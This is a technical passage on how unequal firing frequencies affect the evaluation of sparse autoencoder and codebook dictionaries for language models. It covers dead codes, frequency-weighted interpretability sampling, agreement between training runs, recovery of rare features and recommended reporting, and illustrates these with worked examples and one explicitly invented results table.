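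| Codes | Maximum bits per token | Bits with a = 1 | Perplexity with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 740 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 11.5 | 2,900 |

Making a codebook ten times larger multiplies its perplexity by only about four. Unequal use also lowers the capacity of codebooks with larger k. Tamkin and colleagues calculated a capacity of 91 bits for 8 codes out of 10,000 by assuming that every combination is equally likely. With a = 1, such a codebook can carry at most 63 bits.

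Low perplexity can be a sign of codebook collapse, in which training ends with only a small part of the codebook in use. Like dead latents, codes that never fire get no gradient from the prediction loss.

Perplexity alone can't distinguish collapse from a power law. A codebook with 740 equally used codes and 9,260 dead ones has the same perplexity as one whose 10,000 codes are all used, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The first could shrink to 740 codes without any loss, but removing the 9,260 least-used codes from the second would discard the rare patterns they represent. Researchers should therefore report the number of active codes as well as the perplexity.

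### Active codes in a known system

Tamkin and colleagues counted the active codes in their model of an artificial system with 100 states, where a code is active if it fires at least once in about 1.3 million tokens. Each state is written as two digits. The model has four layers, and each layer has five codebooks of 10,000 codes, one for each of its four attention heads and one for its MLP.

| Layer | Active codes per attention head | Active codes in the MLP layer |
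|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293 to 657 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,103 to 3,071 | 943 |
| 3 | 282 to 1,233 | 247 |

In total, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes (7%) were active. Rare features can't explain why the rest were inactive. The most specific features that Tamkin and colleagues looked for were the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it, and each would occur about 950 times in the sample on average.

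The number of active codes in each MLP layer roughly follows the number of things to represent. In layer 0, where the codes respond to individual digits, 11 codes were active for 10 digits. In layers 1 and 2, the 1,027 and 943 active codes are not far above the 786 states and state-digit combinations. In layer 3, states that lead to similar predictions often share a code, and fewer codes are active. Using one codebook size for all layers therefore leaves many codes unused in some of them.

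Starting with 10,000 codes may not have been excessive, because Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy than starting with more than the model needed, although they give no figures for this comparison. They suggest that dead codes play some role in training.

One possible explanation is that a large random codebook is more likely to contain a useful starting point for each feature. However, k-means initialisation, which places the initial codes at the centres of clusters of activations, gave no benefit. That counts somewhat against the explanation, since such codes should be good starting points. Another possibility is that a code can be useful early in training and die later, after the network has changed. Recording when each code last fired during training would show how often this happens.

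The best size for training can therefore be larger than the best size for use. Comparing every activation with every code takes time. In speed tests by Tamkin and colleagues, codebooks slowed a 70-million-parameter model by about half and a 410-million-parameter model by 69%. A faster approximate search reduced the slowdowns to 35% and about half, respectively. Deleting dead codes after training would also reduce the number of comparisons, without changing the model's output on any text where those codes never fire.

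## What unequal frequencies do to the interpretation of a feature set

People who study a dictionary may conclude that most of its latents are interpretable, that a certain latent stands for a certain concept, or that the network itself represents that concept. They may also assume that a frequent latent is important, or that a missing latent means a missing concept. Each of these conclusions can be wrong when some latents fire thousands of times as often as others.

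### Scores per latent and scores per firing

Researchers often estimate how much of a dictionary is interpretable by having a person or a language model rate a random sample of its latents. In the worked example of 32,768 latents, almost all the latents in such a sample rarely fire. The table compares this sample with one in which a latent's chance of selection is proportional to its firing frequency.

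| Latents | Expected number in a uniform sample of 100 | Expected number in a sample of 100 weighted by firing |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 dense latents | 0.1 | 20 |
| Ranks 32 to 1,000 | 3 | 39 |
| Ranks 1,001 to 16,384 | 47 | 33 |
| The rarest half | 50 | 8 |

The uniform sample estimates the share of latents that are interpretable, while the sample weighted by firing frequency estimates the share of firings that come from interpretable latents. About nine in ten uniform samples would contain no dense latents. A researcher can easily draw a weighted sample from a TopK autoencoder by picking a random token and then one of its k active latents.

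Peter and Søgaard accounted for frequency when they tested their Gemma-2-2b dictionaries. They removed the dead latents, divided the rest into ten groups by firing frequency, and used 50 latents per group. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each latent from 20 examples, then used it to predict the latent's activations on 10 more. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

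This design represents every part of the ranking equally, but groups of equal size mix very different frequencies at the frequent end. In the worked example, the top tenth of the dictionary would cover frequencies from 49% down to 0.12% and account for 73% of all firings. A draw of 50 latents from that tenth would include about 15 of the top 1,000 and, on average, less than one dense latent. Groups of equal width on a logarithmic frequency scale would avoid this.

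The results are weak evidence that latents that activate more are easier to explain. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the mean correlation was 0.74 for the innermost group of latents and 0.57 for the outermost. But the innermost latents are also trained to reconstruct activations without the others, so frequency may not be the cause.

Peter and Søgaard ran a second test on 400 latents, in which a language model judged whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The first groups of latents scored above average, and scores dropped quickly in the groups after them. The paper describes these groups as frequency quantiles in the text but as groups of latent indices in the plot's caption, so the result is uncertain evidence about frequency.

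In other dictionaries, interpretability may not rise steadily with frequency. McDougall and colleagues found frequent latents slightly harder to interpret in Gemma Scope 2, while Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of their ultra-low-frequency cluster. An average over the whole dictionary would hide a pattern in which the rarest and most frequent latents are both harder to interpret than those in between.

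The percentage of latents reported as interpretable also depends on whether dead latents are counted, and either choice is legitimate. If 65% of a dictionary's latents are dead, as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and raters can interpret 80% of the living ones, then only 28% of all the latents are interpretable.

### Explanations built from a few examples

In the worked example, finding 20 firings of the median latent takes about 86,000 tokens on average, and finding 20 firings of the rarest takes 172,000. If firings come in bursts of 14, those 20 may come from only one or two passages. Collecting 20 separate bursts would take about 1.2 million tokens for the median latent and 2.4 million for the rarest.

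A broad latent can look specific when there are only a few examples of it firing. Suppose a latent responds to court cases of every kind, but the sample contains only two passages about courts, both on patents. A careful reader would label the latent "patent law", and both examples would fit that label.

Peter and Søgaard needed 30 examples per latent for their correlation test and computed their evaluation metrics on 100,000 held-out tokens. If the examples came from those tokens, a power law with a slope of 1.2 implies that about half of the latents in the smallest dictionary fired fewer than 30 times. A researcher must either skip these latents or explain them from fewer examples. Skipping them would leave the rarest groups with only the latents that happened to fire often enough.

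Frequent latents have many examples, and the difficulty is choosing among them. In *Position*, an automated procedure recorded each latent's activations over 100,000 texts and selected the ten segments that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1 then used these segments, with the most active tokens marked, to write an explanation.

If each text had 100 tokens, the most frequent latent in the worked example would fire about 4.9 million times in that collection and the rarest about 1,160 times. The same procedure would therefore describe one latent from the ten strongest of 4.9 million firings and the other from the ten strongest of 1,160. This matters because weak activations can be far less reliable than strong ones, as they were for the Arabic-script latent. An explanation based on the strongest examples would then be accurate for those examples but wrong about many of the latent's other firings.

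If an explanation fits all of 10 randomly chosen firings of a latent, then with 95% confidence it fails for at most 26% of the latent's firings. With 100 random firings that all fit, the limit is 3%. The ten strongest firings give no such limit, even if they all fit, because they are not a random sample.

Strong examples can also make two different latents look the same. *Position* matched the latents of two separately trained dictionaries and compared their explanations. One pair received nearly identical explanations about the word "yellow", rated 9 out of 10 for similarity. Yet the pair belonged to a group whose matched directions had cosine similarities of only 0.34 to 0.58, or angles of about 55 to 70 degrees. Most pairs in that group had less similar explanations, with an average rating of 4.1.

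#### High accuracy on a rare latent

Scores for explanations often give equal weight to texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't. Balanced accuracy, which Peter and Søgaard used in their second test, averages the share of firings and the share of non-firings that a judge correctly recognises. Because the measure doesn't depend on how common firings are, it is convenient for comparing latents but a poor guide to how an explanation would perform on ordinary text.

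Suppose a judge using a feature's explanation correctly identifies 95% of firings and 99% of non-firings, for a balanced accuracy of 97%. The table shows what share of the tokens the judge flags would be real firings.

| Rank in the worked example | Firing frequency | Share of picked tokens that are real firings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 78% |
| 16,384 (median) | 0.023% | 2% |

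For the median latent, 98% of the tokens that match the explanation would not activate it. An explanation that is slightly too broad barely lowers balanced accuracy, but for a rare latent it matches far more tokens than activate the latent. A simple check is to search ordinary text for tokens that match the explanation and count how many activate the latent.

### Agreement between training runs

Even if an explanation of a latent is correct, the latent may be an accident of training rather than a reflection of something in the network. One test is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights and look for the same latent. *Position* measures agreement by pairing the latents of two dictionaries one to one so that their decoder directions are as similar as possible overall. The score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign.

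The main experiment used TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents and k = 20, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Agreement rose steadily with firing frequency.

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
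| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

Even the rarest group agreed far better than chance. Pythia-160M's activation vectors have 768 entries, and *SynthSAEBench* calculates that each of 16,384 random directions in a space of that size has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. Real latents aren't spread out randomly, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher, but the rarest group's 0.514 is well above it.

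At their measured frequencies, the rarest latents would have fired only 50 to 1,200 times during the whole training run, so they had few chances to settle. The large standard deviation also means that some rare latents had close counterparts in the other run while others had none, so a low frequency doesn't prove that a latent is unstable. To check whether a particular rare latent is stable, a researcher has to look for its counterpart directly.

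The overall average hides the lower scores of the 127 rarest pairs because they make up less than 1% of the dictionary. Leaving them out would raise the average by less than 0.003. An overall score of about 0.8 is therefore too optimistic an estimate for a latent that fires once per million tokens.

*Position* probably exaggerates the trend by assigning each pair the lower of its two latents' frequencies. When a latent has no real counterpart, the matching procedure still pairs it with a leftover latent. If the two frequencies were unrelated, the lower one would fall below the dictionary's median 75% of the time. Bad matches would therefore be overrepresented in the rare groups even if frequent and rare latents were equally likely to lack a counterpart. Matched latents tended to have similar frequencies, especially at the frequent end, which limits the distortion. Sorting pairs only by the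 frequency of the latent from the first run would remove most of the distortion.

The trend also appeared in ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders for the same model, but overall agreement varied greatly with the design. It was 0.82 for TopK, 0.74 for Gated, 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for ReLU. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, JumpReLU reached 0.74 and TopK 0.79. These figures are favourable because *Position* uses the settings that gave the highest agreement for each design.

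#### Agreement without a true feature, and the reverse

Two runs can agree poorly even when their latents are good, particularly when a dictionary has more latents than it needs. Using artificial data with 80 equally common features and 160 latents, *Position* found that the learned directions matched the true ones closely (similarity 0.95), while two runs agreed at only 0.77. Each true feature had several good latents in each run, and the matching procedure did not always pair the same ones.

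Useless latents can also recur between training runs. In the replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, a cluster of rarely firing latents shared one encoder direction, and that direction reappeared after training from a different random start. Agreement between runs rules out pure chance as the cause, but not a systematic effect of the training method.

#### Artificial data with a power law

*Position* then made the frequencies unequal. The artificial data had 800 features in 10 clusters of 80, and every input contained eight features from a single cluster. The cluster probabilities followed a power law. The dictionary had only 80 latents.

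The number of latents matching a cluster's features grew faster than the cluster's probability, roughly as the probability to the power 1.3 to 1.5. With a = 1, the most common cluster appeared in 34% of inputs and, under the fitted rule, gets 45% of the latents, or about 36. The rarest cluster appeared in 3.4% of inputs and gets fewer than two latents for its 80 features. Latents also matched the true features more closely in common clusters.

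*Position* explains the link between frequency and agreement by the number of latents each cluster gets. Frequent clusters would have at least as many latents as features, while rare clusters would have too few. But in this experiment, even the most common cluster had fewer latents than features. At a = 2, the steepest case, the rule gives it only about 61 latents for 80 features.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because the artificial activation vectors had only 20 entries. By a rough calculation, a random direction in 20 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.68 to the nearest of 800 random features. In a comparable experiment with equally common clusters, the trained latents averaged about 0.74, only modestly higher.

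A larger experiment used 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters. Cluster frequencies followed a shifted power law with a = 1.05 and b = 5 for the first 40,000 ranks, then fell extremely steeply. Agreement depended only weakly on frequency with 80 or 160 latents, moderately strongly with 1,000, and strongly over a wide range of frequencies with 10,000.

Those dictionaries were trained on 100,000 examples. Under the stated power law, clusters beyond about rank 9,600 would appear less than once on average, so no dictionary could have learned them reliably, however many latents it had. *Position* attributes poor agreement on rare features to a shortage of latents, but a shortage of examples would produce the same result. Training again with ten times as many examples and the same number of latents would help distinguish the two explanations.

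### Recovering known rare features

*SynthSAEBench* allows a more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Its standard version uses a power law with a = 0.5 and firing probabilities between 0.05% and 40%. Features also depend on one another, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as golden retrievers, can be present only if a general one, such as dogs, is too.

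The benchmark scores each latent by how well its firings detect the true feature it matches best. Among dictionaries with 4,096 latents, the best type averaged an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. The average is over latents, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features, or three quarters, have no latent of their own. A dictionary can therefore score well while missing most of the rare features.

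Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, score rare features separately. They gave the dictionary 16,384 latents, one for every true feature, and averaged F1 over the least frequent quarter of the features, so a feature that no latent detects lowers the average.

They also explain why rare features take so long to learn. If a feature is present on a share f of inputs, the average gradient on its direction is proportional to f. Under ordinary gradient descent, with the firings held fixed, the remaining error in that direction shrinks over training time t as

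e^(−η·f·t)

where η is the learning rate. A feature that is a hundredth as frequent needs a hundred times as long for the same proportional improvement. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, the slowest direction takes at least N^a times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser behind most sparse autoencoders, reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it. Under simplified conditions, the ratio is still at least N^(a/2), which is 181 for a = 1 and 32,768 latents.

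Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, a model that divides this frequency factor out of each update. It finds the active latents for each input by repeated adjustment rather than with an encoder, so that overlapping latents compete to account for the same evidence. With these updates, the model reached an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 training steps. Two versions that learned their dictionaries by ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000 steps.

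That comparison is informative because the rare features had plenty of examples. With 2,048 inputs per step, even the rarest feature would have occurred about 100,000 times in 100,000 steps. A dictionary can therefore fail to learn a rare feature even after training on many examples of it, just because common features dominate the updates. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the update rule may not account for the whole difference. BeFOND is also slow, taking 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK in their measurements.

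Features in real networks can be much rarer than those in the benchmark, where the rarest feature is present on 0.05% of inputs. In the worked example, the median latent fires on 0.023% of tokens, and only 23% of latents fire on at least 0.05%. On Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues found that BeFOND's latents were better than those of the other methods for detecting concepts and changing one attribute at a time. These scores don't separate rare concepts from common ones, so they don't establish that BeFOND's advantage on rare features carries over to language models.

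### Frequency and importance

When Peter and Søgaard pruned their dictionaries, keeping the latents with the highest mean squared activation worked better than keeping the most frequent ones. This suggests that frequency is not the best measure of a latent's importance, even though a frequent latent takes part in reconstructing more tokens.

A rare latent can matter more to reconstruction than a common one, because squared error depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. If latents overlap little, removing one that fires on 10% of tokens with strength 1 adds about 0.10 to the average squared error, while removing one that fires on 1% of tokens with strength 5 adds about 0.25.

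Splitting also affects the ranking. If a dictionary divides one property equally among ten latents, each contributes a tenth as much and ranks lower, although the property is as important as before. Peter and Søgaard suspect that this limited their pruning. When they cut their dictionary of 65,536 latents down to its top 16,384, it did better than a dictionary trained at that size, but worse than one cut to the same size from 32,768. They suggest that larger dictionaries dilute importance more. One way to test this would be to add up the contributions of latents with similar directions before ranking them.

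Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of what affects the language model's predictions, because it treats all directions in the activation vector alike, while the predictions depend more on some than on others. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction error and the effect on the model's prediction loss. They compared whole dictionaries, so the correlation could be weaker for single latents.

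Reconstruction can improve while the latents match the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* includes autoencoders that choose their active latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best explains the remaining error. They reconstructed the artificial activations better than any other type but were poor at recovering the true features. With more overlap between the features, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well. A latent that contributes a lot to such a reconstruction may not correspond to anything in the data.

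A researcher can measure a latent's importance to the model by switching it off and recording how much the predictions change. Because latents fire at different frequencies, their relative importance depends on which tokens the researcher averages over. Suppose that switching off one latent raises the loss by 0.001 on the 50% of tokens where it fires, while switching off another raises it by 1 on the 0.01% of tokens where it fires. The first matters five times as much when averaged over all tokens, but the second matters a thousand times as much when each is averaged only over the tokens where it fires. Someone compressing a model would want the average over all tokens, while someone investigating an unusual error would want the average over firings.

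### When no latent responds to a concept

If nobody can find a latent for a concept, the network may not represent the concept, or the dictionary may have failed to learn it. Finding none is stronger evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept when the dictionary was more likely to learn it. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that the network represents the concept. If a dictionary would have a latent for it 90% of the time when the network does, finding none lowers that chance to 9%. If the dictionary would have one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

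A dictionary usually has no latent for a rare concept. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary with 65,536 live latents has an even chance of containing one for a concept mentioned about once in 65,536 tokens, so it would probably have none for a concept mentioned once in 10 million.

The amount of training text is another limit. The table shows how often such a concept would appear in an autoencoder's training text if that text were typical. The Gemma Scope figures come from Vafaii and colleagues.

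| Dictionaries | Training tokens | Expected occurrences of a concept found once in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard, Gemma-2-2b | 50 million | 5 |
| *Position*, Pythia-160M | 500 million | 50 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents | 4 billion | 400 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,768 latents or more | 8 billion | 800 |

A concept that appears only five times in an autoencoder's training data could appear about 100,000 times in the trillion tokens used to train the language model, so the model could easily represent it. The choice of text can matter much more than the amount, because a concept that is rare on web pages may be common in legal or medical documents. A dictionary trained on one kind of text therefore gives little evidence about concepts found mainly in another.

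*SynthSAEBench* shows that a feature can be missing from a dictionary and still be present in the data. Its data contains features that have no latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary, and inspecting the dictionary alone would not reveal that they exist.

A more direct test is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether a concept is present. Probes for the benchmark's 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoders. The probes had the correct labels during training, which autoencoders never get. For a real concept, somebody first has to collect labelled examples, and a rare concept may need a targeted search. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If a probe fails despite having plenty of examples, that is much better evidence that the information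 is absent than a missing latent is.

### What to state about a feature set

*Position* recommends that researchers routinely publish agreement scores, ideally together with firing frequencies. Reporting frequencies would help with every other score too. A reader needs to know at least how many latents are alive, how many tokens the researchers counted, which frequencies their sample covered and how they weighted the results.

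Because firings cluster, the number of separate documents matters as well as the number of tokens. Researchers should also state the activation threshold they use to count a latent as firing.

The invented results below show how a study of the worked example could present the rest. The study samples 100 latents from each frequency band, whereas a uniform sample of 300 would contain only three or four from the top band.

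| Firing frequency | Latents in the band | Share of all firings | Latents sampled | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 373 | 47% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3,425 | 27% | 100 | 90% |
| Below 0.1% | 28,970 | 26% | 100 | 80% |

The interpretable share is 81% if each band is weighted by its number of latents and 69% if it is weighted by its firings. Readers could not compare either percentage with other work if a study reported it without the weighting. The bottom band also covers a very wide range of ranks, so a study of rare features would need to divide it further.

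Researchers can avoid choosing a single weighting by publishing the firing frequency of every latent alongside the individual scores of the latents they sampled. For this dictionary, that would be 32,768 frequencies, a tiny amount of data compared with the dictionary's weights. Readers could calculate the average that suits their purpose and check whether the latent they care about fires as often as the ones in the sample.
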